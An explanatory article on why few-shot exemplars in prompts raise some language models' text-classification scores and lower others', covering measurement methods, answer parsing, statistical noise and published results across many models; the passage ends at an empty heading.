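# Why examples in the prompt help some language models classify and mislead others

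## What exemplars are and how their effect is measured

Text classification is the task of giving a text one label from a fixed set, such as "spam" and "not spam", "positive" and "negative", or forty kinds of complaint. Developers used to build a classifier by training a model on thousands of texts that people had labelled. With a large language model, the user can instead describe the task in ordinary words, add the text and take the label from the model's reply. Many users also put a few solved cases before the new text. With some models these cases raise the share of correct labels, but with others they make no difference or lower it.

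### From text to a label

A language model computes a probability for each possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. It first gives every token in its vocabulary a raw score, called a logit, then uses a standard formula to convert the logits into probabilities that add up to one. To produce a reply, software picks a token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text, and runs the model again on the longer text. Inside the model, attention heads carry information from earlier tokens to later ones. At each position, a head weights the earlier tokens and combines what the model has computed about them. A label early in a prompt can change the answer at the end because these heads carry information about it forward.

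A prompt is the text that the user supplies. Here is a short one for classifying a product review:

```
Decide whether the review is positive or negative.

Review: The hinge snapped within a week.
Sentiment:
```

The model's continuation after the last colon is the answer. The same prompt with two solved cases looks like this:

```
Decide whether the review is positive or negative.

Review: The film drags on for three hours.
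Sentiment: negative

Review: The soup arrived hot and the waiter was kind.
Sentiment: positive

Review: The hinge snapped within a week.
Sentiment:
```

Each solved case, input and answer together, is called an exemplar, the term used in *The Prompt Report* (Schulhoff, Ilie and colleagues, 2024), a survey of prompting. The review of the hinge is the query, and the two permitted answers make up the label space. Zero-shot prompting uses no exemplars and few-shot prompting uses a small number, though what counts as small varies. In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020), which introduced OpenAI's model GPT-3, few-shot usually meant 10 to 100 exemplars, as many as fitted into the model's context window of 2,048 tokens.

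Exemplars do not change the model's weights, the numbers set by training. Researchers call the change in behaviour that exemplars cause in-context learning, but Schulhoff and colleagues consider the word "learn" misleading, because an exemplar may only specify a task that was already in the training data. Brown and colleagues left open whether GPT-3 learns new tasks from exemplars, and thought the answer might differ from task to task. They thought the model must have learned translation in training, but may well learn from the prompt how to unscramble words.

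How much explanation a prompt needs depends on the kind of model. A base model is trained only to predict the next token, so it treats a request as text to continue and might respond to the bare hinge prompt by writing another review. In *How to Evaluate When You Don't Know How to Evaluate?*, Qian, Samuel and colleagues (2026) give this ambiguity as the reason for showing exemplars to base models. An instruction-tuned model is a base model that has been further trained to follow written requests. A reasoning model has been further trained to work through a problem in writing before it answers.

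According to *BERT-as-a-Judge* (Gisserot-Boukhlef, Boizard and colleagues, 2026), developers have traditionally scored base models by label probabilities or with exemplars in the prompt, while zero-shot generation has become the standard for instruction-tuned models. Published scores for the two kinds of model may therefore differ in both the number of exemplars and the scoring method, so comparing them cannot isolate the effect of exemplars.

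### The effect as a difference between two scores

The effect of exemplars is the few-shot score minus the zero-shot score, for the same model on the same test set. If a model labels 70% of reviews correctly without exemplars and 76% with them, the effect is +6 percentage points. The instruction and the scoring rule should also stay fixed, or the difference will include the effects of changing them.

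The few-shot score also depends on which exemplars the experimenter picks. Brown and colleagues drew them at random from the training set. For most tasks they made a new draw for every query, so their scores average over many draws. A study that uses one fixed set measures the effect of that set. Scores also vary by chance. On one test set of 1,500 items, Brown and colleagues estimated a standard deviation of 1.2 points for a single score, and the difference between two scores can be noisier still. A difference of about one point on a set of that size is therefore weak evidence of a real effect.

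Then there is the choice of score. Accuracy is the share of queries that receive the correct label, and it favours whatever works on the largest class. Macro-F1 gives every class the same weight. For one class, precision is the share of the model's uses of that label that are correct, and recall is the share of the texts in that class that receive it. The class's F1 is the harmonic mean of the two:

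F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Macro-F1 is the unweighted average of the F1 scores for all classes. Suppose a test set holds 90 positive and 10 negative reviews, and a model labels them all positive when given no exemplars (zero-shot). With exemplars, it correctly labels nine of the negative reviews but mislabels 14 of the positive ones.

| Prompt | Positive reviews correct (of 90) | Negative reviews correct (of 10) | Accuracy | Macro-F1 |
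|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 90 | 0 | 90% | 0.47 |
| Few-shot | 76 | 9 | 85% | 0.73 |

With the zero-shot prompt, F1 is 0.95 for the positive class and 0 for the negative class. With the few-shot prompt, the scores are 0.91 and 0.55. The exemplars lower accuracy by five points but raise macro-F1 from about 0.48 to 0.73. Both measures are valid, and someone who needs to find unhappy customers will prefer the few-shot prompt.

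*Macro F1 and Macro F1* (2019) documents two formulas in use under the name macro-F1. One averages the F1 values of the classes, while the other averages precision and recall over the classes before combining them. The second formula would give the few-shot prompt 0.77 instead of 0.73, and on unbalanced data it can reward a heavily biased classifier and change the ranking of two systems. The paper recommends the first formula.

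### Two ways of reading an answer

In one method the model never writes anything. The experimenter appends each allowed label to the prompt in turn and computes how probable the model makes it. For a prompt x and a label made of the tokens a₁, a₂ and so on, the score is a sum of logarithms:

score(a) = log P(a₁ | x) + log P(a₂ | x, a₁) + …

The label with the highest score counts as the answer. Each extra token lowers the score, which puts long labels at a disadvantage, so experimenters often divide the score by the label's length. Brown and colleagues did this on most tasks. On three others, they divided the label's probability by its probability after "Answer:" alone, to correct for words that are common whatever the question.

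This method always returns an allowed label, even when the model would otherwise have written something else. This is a serious problem for a popular shortcut that uses only the probabilities of the reply's first token. *My Answer is C* (2024) compared those probabilities with the text that instruction-tuned models went on to write and found a large mismatch. The first-token results were also more sensitive to prompt format than the written answers.

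In the other method, the model writes a reply and a program called an extractor, or parser, reduces it to a label, turning "This phrase is positive" into "positive". This is closer to how people use these models, but it can count a right judgement as wrong. If the reply to the hinge review is "The customer is clearly unhappy", a human reader can tell that the label is negative, but a program that searches for "positive" or "negative" finds neither word. Many test programs score such a reply as an error. Test designers can choose how strict the parser is. *Penalty-Framed No-Valid-Option MCQA* (2026) distinguishes a strict parser, which accepts only the exact form that the prompt prescribes, from a robust one, which tolerates small variations in the marker before the answer.

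Rule-based parsers can greatly understate a model's accuracy. Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues had 36 instruction-tuned models answer zero-shot, then scored the answers with both a rule-based parser and a judge model that agreed with human raters 97.5% of the time. On multiple-choice questions, the parser scored Alibaba's Qwen-3 32B 23.8 points lower than the judge did, but the two scores were almost the same for several models in Google's Gemma-3 family. Because exemplars show the answer format as well as the task, they can raise a parser's score without making the model's answers more accurate.

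How a test presents the options and computes the scores can change which model looks better. Qian and colleagues ranked six small Norwegian base models under two setups that differed in both respects, each with five exemplars in the prompt. One ranking was largely the reverse of the other.

### What exemplars did for GPT-3

Brown and colleagues trained eight base models of similar design, from 125 million to 175 billion parameters (the adjustable weights), and tested each with and without exemplars. GPT-3 usually refers to the largest. One test was SuperGLUE, a collection of eight English language-understanding tasks (Wang, Pruksachatkun and colleagues, 2019). With 32 exemplars per task, the largest model's average development-set score rose from 58.2 to 73.2, and the smallest model's from 40.6 to 50.2. On BoolQ, a SuperGLUE task with yes/no questions about a short passage, the largest model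 gained 17 points and the smallest lost almost seven. Across 42 benchmarks combined, few-shot accuracy rose faster with model size than zero-shot accuracy.

However, the SuperGLUE averages overstate how much the exemplars help. One of the eight tasks, WiC, asks whether a word has the same sense in two sentences, and the zero-shot score on it was zero at every model size. Giving the same label every time would have got about half the items right, so the zeros more likely reflect how the test elicited or scored the answers than any judgement about word senses. Without WiC, the average gain shrinks to about nine points for the largest model and under four for the smallest. The smallest model also scored zero without exemplars on CB, a three-way task about whether a text commits its writer to a claim. Without CB as well, the smallest model's gain becomes a loss of about one point, while the largest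 keeps a gain of between six and seven. The gain still grows with model size, but the exemplars seem to have done little for the smallest model beyond getting it to answer in a form that could be marked correct.

The two scores also differ in practice on CB. Wang and colleagues prescribed both accuracy and the unweighted average of F1 over the classes because CB's neutral class is small. On the test set, GPT-3 with exemplars reached 75.6% accuracy but an F1 of 52.0. On the development set, exemplars added almost 36 points of accuracy and about 14 of F1, though that set has fewer than 60 items, so a single answer changes accuracy by nearly two points.

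On several tasks, exemplars barely changed accuracy. GPT-3 scored 88.3% zero-shot and 88.6% few-shot on the Winograd schemas, where the task is to find what a pronoun refers to. On the harder set of ARC, a collection of school science questions, it scored 51.4% zero-shot and 51.5% few-shot. Its few-shot test score on WiC was 49.4%, no better than guessing. On ANLI, a deliberately difficult test of whether one sentence follows from another, all the smaller models stayed near the 33% expected from guessing, with or without exemplars. Brown and colleagues noticed that many of the weak results were on tasks that compare two pieces of text, and suspected that a model that reads only from left to right is poorly suited to them.

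One clear case of harm was on LAMBADA, a non-classification task in which a model has to supply the last word of a passage. Exemplars in a fill-in-the-blank format raised the largest model's score from 76.2% to 86.4% but cut the smallest model's from 42.7% to 22.0%. A single exemplar lowered the score at every size. The zero-shot prompts used a different layout, which may account for some of the change, but the same few-shot prompts helped one model and hurt another.

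These results are for base models from 2020, and instruction tuning soon changed the baseline. *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners* (2021) describes FLAN, a 137-billion-parameter model that Google researchers tuned on many tasks written as instructions, excluding the type of task being tested. FLAN without exemplars beat GPT-3 with exemplars by a wide margin on BoolQ, ANLI and RTE, another test of whether one sentence follows from another. The two models differ in size and training data, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the tuning, but it shows that a model can do without exemplars on tasks where GPT-3 had needed them.

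### A wrong label, an unreadable answer, borrowed content

If the few-shot prompt about the hinge produced the reply "positive", a parser could read the answer and it would be one of the allowed labels, but it would be the wrong label. The reply "The customer is clearly unhappy" reflects the right judgement, but a parser could not read it. The reply "negative, because the soup was cold" has the correct label, but the soup comes from an exemplar and has nothing to do with the hinge. This is topic leakage, which occurs when an exemplar's subject matter or wording appears in the output although the query does not call for it.

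When only accuracy is measured, "positive" and "The customer is clearly unhappy" count as the same error, and the reply about the soup counts as correct. Unreadable answers are easy to count separately. *QVAC Genesis III* (2026) reports a valid-answer rate alongside correctness, with separate codes for replies that contain no clear answer and replies that contain several. To detect leaked wording, a person or program has to compare the output with the exemplars. The bare reply "positive" is harder to diagnose, since the model may have misjudged the review or may have repeated the label of the exemplar just above it, which is called label copying. To tell which happened, the experimenter has to change the exemplar's label and see whether the answer changes with it.

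## Which models gain from exemplars and which lose

Among the GPT-3 models of 2020, the larger ones gained more from exemplars. Later comparisons, nearly all on instruction-tuned models, do not show this pattern. Exemplars raise most models' scores on most tasks, some by 20 or 30 points, but in each of the five comparisons below they lower at least one model's score on at least one task. The models that lose include one with 3 billion parameters, but also the two best zero-shot classifiers in one of the tests.

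### Large gains on a small test, small gains for a strong model

In *LAZYREVIEW A Dataset for Uncovering Lazy Thinking in NLP Peer Reviews*, Purkayastha, Li and colleagues (2025) asked seven instruction-tuned models with 6 to 13 billion parameters to find "lazy thinking" in reviews of research papers. The term covers criticism that rests on a rule of thumb, such as calling a result "not novel" without citing any earlier work. The coarse task is to decide whether a passage is lazy thinking, and the fine-grained task is to pick which kind it is from a long list.

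The team tried one, two and three exemplars, and compared a fixed choice with exemplars retrieved for each query. Extra exemplars did not help and the fixed choice did best, so the main results use one fixed exemplar. On a set of 50 passages, it raised the accuracy of all seven models on both tasks. SciTülu, a model tuned for scientific text, and Google's Gemma gained the most coarse accuracy. The team also tested prompts with and without the exemplar on three test splits of the full dataset of 500 labelled passages, and the results were quite different. The table shows coarse accuracy in percent when the prompt contains only the passage.

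| Model | 50 passages: zero-shot → one exemplar | Change | Three splits: zero-shot → one exemplar | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SciTülu 7B | 51.1 → 72.2 | +21.1 | 27.3 → 29.1 | +1.8 |
| Gemma 1.1 7B | 55.6 → 75.6 | +20.0 | 57.0 → 63.1 | +6.1 |
| Mistral 7B | 74.4 → 86.7 | +12.3 | 51.1 → 59.1 | +8.0 |
| Llama 2 7B | 80.0 → 84.4 | +4.4 | 52.2 → 58.2 | +6.0 |
| Qwen 7B | 82.7 → 86.7 | +4.0 | 53.4 → 61.6 | +8.2 |
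| Yi 1.5 6B | 71.3 → 74.5 | +3.2 | 57.2 → 62.2 | +5.0 |
| Llama 2 13B | 71.2 → 73.1 | +1.9 | 51.8 → 59.4 | +7.6 |

All seven models gain on both tests, but their ranking by size of gain changes. SciTülu has the largest gain on the 50 passages and the smallest on the splits, where it scores well below random guessing with or without the exemplar. Qwen ranks fifth on the passages and first on the splits. A few results on the splits are losses. When the prompt included the whole review, the exemplar lowered Mistral's coarse accuracy from 58.8% to 57.4%. On the fine-grained task it lowered Mistral's accuracy from 21.0% to 18.6%, which the paper's table lists as a gain of 2.4. Both losses are smaller than the variation between splits, which is about four points.

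The coarse exemplar was a passage labelled "Lazy Thinking", so part of a model's gain could have come from choosing that label more often. Choosing it every time could not have produced a gain, because even the more common of the two labels fits only 52.3% of the 50 passages. Purkayastha and colleagues show which kinds of lazy thinking Qwen confuses, but they did not count how often any model repeated the exemplar's label or wording, so their results neither show nor rule out label copying.

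The newest and strongest model in these comparisons gains much less. In *TextReasoningBench*, Guo, Zhang and Qin (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and Alibaba's much smaller Qwen3-8B between December 2025 and February 2026, zero-shot and with four exemplars. The models classified news items by topic (AG News, four classes), questions by the kind of answer they call for (TREC, six classes), sentences by sentiment (SST-2), and tweets by whether they were ironic (SemEval-2018) or sarcastic (iSarcasmEval). Each model either answered directly or first reasoned in writing. The table gives macro-F1 scores from 0 to 100, zero-shot and then with exemplars.

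| Dataset | GPT-5.2, direct | GPT-5.2, reasoning first | Qwen3-8B, direct | Qwen3-8B, reasoning first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG News | 87.9 → 88.5 | 86.7 → 88.1 | 78.3 → 86.0 | 83.9 → 85.0 |
| TREC | 92.6 → 93.4 | 92.3 → 93.4 | 81.8 → 78.3 | 76.0 → 85.9 |
| SST-2 | 95.3 → 96.0 | 95.3 → 96.2 | 92.9 → 93.8 | 90.6 → 92.8 |
| Irony | 85.9 → 86.7 | 86.0 → 89.2 | 44.0 → 60.7 | 66.1 → 78.2 |
| Sarcasm | 75.0 → 76.0 | 75.3 → 78.2 | 32.0 → 42.3 | 53.0 → 63.1 |

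GPT-5.2 gains from exemplars in all ten comparisons, by about a point or less when it answers directly and by up to 3.2 points when it reasons first. We cannot tell from these figures whether the stronger models released since then still gain.

Exemplars raise Qwen3-8B's score by almost eight points on AG News and by more than ten on irony and sarcasm when it answers directly. On sarcasm, it classified 32% of the tweets correctly without exemplars and 44% with them, which is still worse than guessing at random between the two labels. On TREC, exemplars lower its score by 3.5 points. (The paper's text gives this loss as 4.27, which is a percentage of the zero-shot score.) Guo and colleagues suggest that the model may have overfitted to the exemplars. If so, it did this only when answering directly, because exemplars raised its TREC score by ten points when it reasoned first.

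### Losses among weak and strong models

A clearer case of harm comes from software engineering, where developers sort a program's written requirements into types. *Are Prompts All You Need?* (Binkhonain and Alfayaz, 2025) tested five models on three such tasks. The first separates functional requirements (what the program must do) from non-functional ones (how well, how safely or under what conditions it must do it). The second sorts non-functional requirements into ten kinds, such as usability and legal. The third separates security requirements from all others. The prompts held zero, one, three or five exemplars, which the authors picked at random without trying to cover every class. The cells show macro-F1 with zero, one, three and five exemplars, in that order.

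| Model | Functional or not | Ten kinds | Security or not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku | 0.73, 0.66, 0.87, 0.86 | 0.75, 0.78, 0.85, 0.85 | 0.57, 0.72, 0.66, 0.77 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.57, 0.75, 0.87, 0.88 | 0.88, 0.85, 0.85, 0.85 | 0.48, 0.79, 0.76, 0.79 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.65, 0.82, 0.88, 0.92 | 0.83, 0.89, 0.83, 0.90 | 0.68, 0.83, 0.82, 0.85 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.53, 0.64, 0.81, 0.88 | 0.82, 0.82, 0.82, 0.82 | 0.73, 0.81, 0.81, 0.87 |
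| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.67, 0.40, 0.53, 0.61 | 0.68, 0.75, 0.76, 0.80 | 0.58, 0.65, 0.43, 0.48 |

With five exemplars, four of the models gain between 0.13 and 0.35 on the two tasks with two labels. Llama, the smallest model, loses on both. On the functional task, its score drops from 0.67 to 0.40 with one exemplar and is still below 0.67 with five. On the security task, it gains with one exemplar but loses with three and five. On the task with ten labels, however, Llama gains with one, three and five exemplars, and its score with five is 0.12 higher than with none.

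Llama's score of 0.40 after the drop is close to what it would get by giving the same answer every time. In the full dataset, 255 of 625 requirements are functional, so labeling everything non-functional would score about 0.37 and labeling everything functional about 0.29. Llama may have given nearly every query the same label, but we cannot tell from the scores which label it was, so we cannot tell whether Llama copied an exemplar.

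DeepSeek-V3 is the only other model that scored below its zero-shot result at every exemplar count on any task. This happened on the ten-kind task, where its zero-shot score was the best of the five models. On the security task, its zero-shot score was the worst and it gained the most from exemplars.

Strong classifiers also lost in a test on political texts. Guides for researchers who label texts with language models often recommend exemplars, and McLaren, Cross and colleagues (2026), in *Magic Words or Methodical Work?*, put this advice to the test. They ran six models with downloadable weights, from 20 to 72 billion parameters, on four tasks:

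- rating how far speakers in EU Council debates approve of a proposal, on a five-point scale (1,110 contributions)
- judging whether sentences from European Parliament speeches mention environmental impacts, and how close these seem (1,037 sentences)
- deciding whether news reports on the US economy are positive or negative (420 segments)
- sorting speeches from New Zealand's parliament into eight topics (4,165 speeches)

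The team used the exemplars in the instructions for human coders and finalized them before running any model. Hardware, numerical precision and prompt templates were the same throughout.

Adding exemplars lowered the average F1 across the tasks for the two best zero-shot models, OpenAI's GPT OSS (by about 0.04) and Qwen 3 (by about 0.03). Gemma 3 hardly changed, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 gained slightly, and DeepSeek R1 gained about 0.05.

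With exemplars, DeepSeek R1's score on the sentences about environmental impacts rose from about 0.39 to 0.68, a gain of 0.29. Its average gain was only 0.05, so if the four tasks count equally, its scores on the other three fell by about 0.09 in total. Qwen 3 scored above 0.68 on the environmental task without exemplars. McLaren and colleagues think exemplars may suit this task because it involves three questions in sequence, each depending on the previous answer. They suggest that several models lost a little on the eight topics because the definitions in the prompt already gave them enough information. They did not test either explanation, and GPT OSS lost on the task where exemplars helped the other models most.

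### Size and family are poor guides

The evidence on whether small models handle exemplars badly is mixed. Llama does worse with exemplars on the software requirements, but Qwen3-8B gains far more from them than GPT-5.2 does. Isolating the effect of size requires comparing models of one generation that differ in little else. Kirkpatrick and Sterken (2025), in *Generics and Default Reasoning in Large Language Models*, tested several such groups among 28 models, most of them from 2023 and 2024. Their task is to judge inferences, which is not ordinary text classification, but the labels are still "yes" and "no". A typical question is whether "Dogs have a tail" and "David is a dog" make it reasonable to infer that David has a tail. The table gives accuracy in percent on the 15 inference patterns that Kirkpatrick and Sterken considered uncontroversial.

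| Model | Zero-shot | With exemplars | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 51.2 | 79.9 | +28.7 |
| Llama 2 13B | 79.9 | 82.7 | +2.8 |
| Llama 2 70B | 78.1 | 77.1 | −1.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 86.9 | 76.6 | −10.3 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 85.1 | 84.6 | −0.5 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 92.7 | 95.0 | +2.3 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 86.4 | 94.5 | +8.1 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 50.8 | 75.9 | +25.1 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 91.4 | 92.7 | +1.3 |
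| Claude 3 Opus | 96.5 | 89.7 | −6.8 |
| GPT-4o, May 2024 | 78.2 | 94.5 | +16.3 |
| GPT-4o, August 2024 | 89.0 | 88.4 | −0.7 |

The effect of model size on the gain from exemplars varies by family. The smallest Llama 2 model gains most, the smaller Llama 3.1 model loses most, and the larger Gemma 2 model gains more than the smaller one. Kirkpatrick and Sterken had to run the 70B Llama models at lower numerical precision than the small ones, which complicates comparisons by size but cannot explain why the small models behave so differently from one another. In the peer-review data, which Llama 2 model gains more depends on the test set. On the fine-grained task, one exemplar added 4.5 points for Llama 2 7B and 13.3 for Llama 2 13B on the 50 passages, but 8.0 for the 7B model and 3.6 for the 13B on the larger splits.

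No model family consistently does worse with exemplars. Both Llama 2 models gained on the peer reviews, Llama 3.1 70B gained slightly on the political texts, and Llama 3.2 3B lost on two kinds of software requirement and gained on the third. Qwen3-8B mostly gained, while the 32-billion-parameter Qwen 3 lost on average. A model's family name may also be a poor guide to which model it was built from. DeepSeek made its 70B version of R1 by further training a Llama model, while several smaller versions started from Qwen models.

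The two GPT-4o results are the hardest to reconcile with any rule based on model family, because they come from versions of the same product three months apart. The August version leads by almost 11 points without exemplars, but the May version leads by six with them.

Whether a model is a reasoning model also doesn't predict whether it gains from exemplars, although a model that works through a problem in writing may need them less. McLaren and colleagues tested three reasoning models and three others. Among the reasoning models, DeepSeek R1 did better with exemplars, while GPT OSS and Qwen 3 did worse.

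### The zero-shot score predicts more, partly for trivial reasons

A model's score without exemplars is a better guide to how much it will gain from them. Of the 28 models that Kirkpatrick and Sterken tested, the ten that scored below 60% zero-shot all gained, by an average of 14.6 points. The other 18 scored 78% or more and gained an average of 1.6 points, though six of them did worse with exemplars.

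The software requirements show the same pattern if Llama is excluded. On the functional task, GPT-4 Turbo starts lowest, followed by DeepSeek, Gemini and Claude, and their gains with five exemplars shrink in the same order, from 0.35 to 0.13. On the security task, DeepSeek starts lowest, followed by Claude, Gemini and GPT-4 Turbo, and the gains again shrink in that order. Since the models rank differently on the two tasks, the gains depend on how well a model does on the task at hand rather than on its general strength.

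Some of this pattern would appear even if exemplars affected all models alike. A model with 95% accuracy can gain at most five points. Chance also contributes, because if bad luck makes a zero-shot score three points too low, the measured gain will be three points too high. Models with unluckily low zero-shot scores therefore tend to show large gains, and models with luckily high ones tend to show small gains or losses. This effect can be considerable on small test sets, but it cannot explain a rise like Llama 2 7B's, from 51% to 80% over hundreds of questions.

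A low score may also have causes that exemplars cannot fix, and then the rule does not hold. SciTülu had by far the lowest coarse score on the peer-review splits and gained least. Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 were the weakest models on the political texts, yet gained less than DeepSeek R1. GPT-4o of May 2024 and Llama 2 70B started within 0.2 points of each other on the inference questions, but one gained 16 points and the other lost one point.

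### How much could be chance

Some of the differences between models are small enough to be noise. When a model answers the same n queries with and without exemplars, the queries that it gets right both times or wrong both times cancel out. Let b be the number of queries that it gets right only with exemplars, and c the number that it gets right only without them. Then

change in accuracy = (b − c) / n

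standard error ≈ √(b + c) / n

where the standard error is the typical size of the error that comes from having tested these queries and not others. A change smaller than about two standard errors is weak evidence of a real effect.

Qwen3-8B's accuracy on TREC fell by three points with exemplars, or 15 of 500 questions. If the exemplars corrected 25 answers and spoiled 40, the standard error is √65 / 500, or 1.6 points, and the loss is a little under two standard errors. If they corrected five and spoiled 20, the standard error is one point and the loss is three standard errors, which is much more convincing. The published table gives only the net change, so readers cannot tell which case is closer to the truth.

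On 50 passages the uncertainty is far larger. SciTülu's gain of 21 points is a net ten or eleven more correct answers. Suppose the exemplar corrected 15 answers and made four right ones wrong. The standard error is then almost nine points, and the true gain could plausibly be as low as 5 points or as high as 38. Gains measured this way are too uncertain to rank models by.

The software requirements results have the same weakness, because Binkhonain and Alfayaz tested on a tenth of each dataset. That leaves about 63 requirements for the functional task, 51 for security and 37 for the ten kinds. Rare classes make macro-F1 even less reliable. The full dataset has ten requirements about fault tolerance, so the test set should hold just one. A model's answer on that one requirement can change its macro-F1 by as much as 0.10, while DeepSeek-V3's loss on this task was only 0.03. Llama's fall of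 0.27 on the functional task is too big to attribute to the small test set, but its loss of 0.06 with five exemplars could be.

There are more political texts, but not for every question. Only about 11% of the European Parliament sentences, or about 112, mention environmental impacts. The second question applies only to these, and the last question to about 45. A few dozen sentences may therefore account for much of DeepSeek R1's jump from 0.39 to 0.68.

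Exemplars probably help GPT-5.2 slightly. With direct answers, it gained 0.7 points on AG News and 0.8 on TREC, about as much as repeated runs of the zero-shot prompt vary. Neither gain would mean much alone, but the model gained in all ten comparisons, which would be unlikely if exemplars had no effect on it.

### One prompt, one draw of exemplars

The results depend on which exemplars the experimenter chose, and a larger test set would not change that. Purkayastha and colleagues and McLaren and colleagues each used the same exemplars for all models. That treats the models equally, but other exemplars might have suited different models. The problem is especially serious with a single exemplar and two labels, because the prompt shows only one of the labels. Llama's worst result on the functional task came from such a prompt, and a different exemplar might have produced a smaller loss or none.

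Which exemplars were drawn may also explain why some scores in the requirements data fall and then recover. Claude scores 0.72 on the security task with one exemplar, 0.66 with three and 0.77 with five. Gemini goes from 0.89 to 0.83 and then to 0.90 on the task with ten kinds of requirement. Over-prompting, a fall in accuracy when exemplars are added beyond the best number, would not normally reverse after two more exemplars. An unhelpful draw or a few lucky answers seem more likely.

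The instruction matters at least as much. Binkhonain and Alfayaz repeated their tests with prompts that told the model to act as an experienced requirements analyst. With the plain instruction, five exemplars raised DeepSeek-V3's score on the security task from 0.48 to 0.79, a gain of 0.31. With the analyst instruction, they raised it from 0.75 to 0.79, a gain of only 0.04. Much of the original gain must have come from information that one more sentence of instruction could also supply.

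With the new instruction, exemplars hurt Llama even more. On the functional task, the instruction raised its zero-shot score from 0.67 to 0.79, but with five exemplars it scored only 0.37. On the security task, Llama scored 0.60 without exemplars and between 0.13 and 0.17 with them. Giving every requirement the same label would have scored at least 0.27. Scores this low suggest that many replies were not valid labels, or that the model swapped the two labels. But with the same instruction and three exemplars, Llama reached 0.89 on the ten kinds, ahead of GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini.

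## What an exemplar can tell a model

As DeepSeek-V3's scores on the security requirements showed, an instruction can provide some of what exemplars provide. To find out what else exemplars provide, researchers have mostly corrupted them in controlled ways, such as by giving them wrong labels, and measured how much of the gain remains.

### Four kinds of information

Take the exemplar "Review: The soup arrived hot and the waiter was kind. Sentiment: positive". A model could learn four things from it:

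- the label space: "positive" is one of the permitted answers
- the answer format: a single lower-case word after "Sentiment:", with no explanation
- the kind of input to expect: short customer reviews in everyday English
- the rule that links input to label: praise gets "positive"

Much of the information in exemplars is redundant if the prompt already contains the instruction "Decide whether the review is positive or negative". The instruction includes both labels, so any model that has learned what the two words mean can infer the rule. If a shop instead sorted its reviews into "tier A" and "tier B" by its own policy, only the exemplars would show the rule.

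Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022) proposed a similar division in *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations* and tested it on six models, including GPT-3, that ranged from 774 million to 175 billion parameters. They scored each model in two ways, so the paper counts 12 models. Direct scoring, the usual method, compares the probabilities of the labels, while channel scoring compares the probabilities of the text given each label. Each prompt contained 16 exemplars.

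To remove the rule linking inputs to labels, the team replaced every exemplar's label with one drawn at random from the label space. Macro-F1 on classification fell by only 2.6 points on average, and by zero to five points for nearly every model. Further tests on two of the models, GPT-J and MetaICL, removed other kinds of information.

| Change to the exemplars | Information removed | Effect on the score |
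|---|---|---|
| Random labels from the label space | rule | 0 to 5 points lower |
| Random labels, and sentences from an unrelated source | rule and kind of input | 3 to 16 points lower than with random labels alone, except for MetaICL with direct scoring |
| Random English words as labels | rule and label space | 5 to 16 points lower than with random labels alone (direct scoring), 0 to 2 (channel) |
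| Texts without labels, or labels without texts | pairing of text and label | close to zero-shot or worse |

Min and colleagues concluded that the models had already learned the rule in pretraining and needed the exemplars mainly for other information about the task. The result is widely known in a stronger form than the data support. In a task with two labels, a random label is still correct half the time. When the team made every label wrong, GPT-J's classification score fell by nearly ten points, though it stayed above the score with no exemplars. On a set of financial news sentences, random labels lowered GPT-J's score by almost 14 points. The team ran only three of the classification tests on GPT-3. With direct scoring, three of the models were hardly better than guessing on many datasets, so incorrect labels could not lower their scores much.

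### How much of the gain depends on the rule

Random labels would do little harm if most of the gain had never come from the rule in the first place. Long, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Does In-Context Learning Really Learn?*, measured this on four instruction-tuned models: two versions of OpenAI's GPT-3.5, Llama 2 13B and Mistral 7B. They used nine classification datasets and five exemplars per prompt, and sorted every reply into one of three groups. A reply could fall outside the label space, such as "neutral" when only "positive" and "negative" are allowed. It could express an allowed label in words that the parser did not recognise. Or it could contain a readable label. They then compared each query's reply with and without exemplars:

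label-space gain = (S₊ − S₋) / N

format gain = (F₊ − F₋) / N

discrimination gain = (wrong to right − right to wrong) / N

N is the number of queries. S₊ counts the correct answers gained when a reply changed from outside the label space to a readable label, and S₋ counts the correct answers lost when a reply changed the other way. F₊ and F₋ are the same counts for replies in unrecognised wording. Discrimination covers the queries that had a readable label both times.

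Suppose a model classifies 100 reviews. Without exemplars, 20 replies fall outside the label space, 10 use wording that the parser cannot read, and 56 of the other 70 are correct. With exemplars, all 100 replies are valid labels that the parser can read. The model now gets 15 of the 20 and 8 of the 10 right. Among the other 70, it corrects six wrong answers but gets seven wrong that it previously had right. Accuracy rises from 56% to 78%, and the 22-point gain splits into 15 for label space, 8 for format and −1 for discrimination. The exemplars look very helpful overall, but they slightly reduce accuracy on the 70 reviews for which the model already gave readable, valid labels.

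Label space and format improved results for every model and dataset. Discrimination contributed least, and on every dataset its contribution was negative for at least one model. It was negative for all the models tested on hate speech and on the two datasets with more than two classes. Exemplars corrected many wrong answers but also made a comparable number of right answers wrong.

The same team then listed the allowed labels in the instruction. With that change alone, both GPT-3.5 models gave readable labels every time, and adding exemplars made almost no difference to accuracy. Incorrect labels in the exemplars lowered the discrimination score but barely changed how many replies became readable, which would explain why Min and colleagues saw such small losses. *When Demonstrations Fail* (2026) reports a similar pattern for models that classify sound recordings, where shuffling the labels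 did not change the share of correctly formatted replies.

The split probably understates discrimination somewhat. If a model outputs "neutral" without exemplars and correctly outputs "negative" with them, the formula attributes the whole correct answer to label space, even if the exemplars also helped the model choose between "negative" and "positive". Long and colleagues also chose their exemplars at random. When they used the exemplars most similar to the query instead, discrimination rose sharply, largely because similar texts tend to have the same label, so copying it tends to give the right answer.

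Exemplars can make a model favor the labels they contain over the correct one. In *In-Context Fixation*, Liu (2026) gave base models eight exemplars in the style of "barks, fetches sticks: dog", but replaced the labels with a mixture of five nonsense words such as "foo" and "vex". Four models put between 42% and 67% of their probability on those five words and less than 0.2% on "dog". When Liu used random but meaningful labels instead, they did little harm, as Min and colleagues had also found. Exemplars could be mislabeled as long as the correct word appeared somewhere among their labels.

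### Recognising a task and learning one

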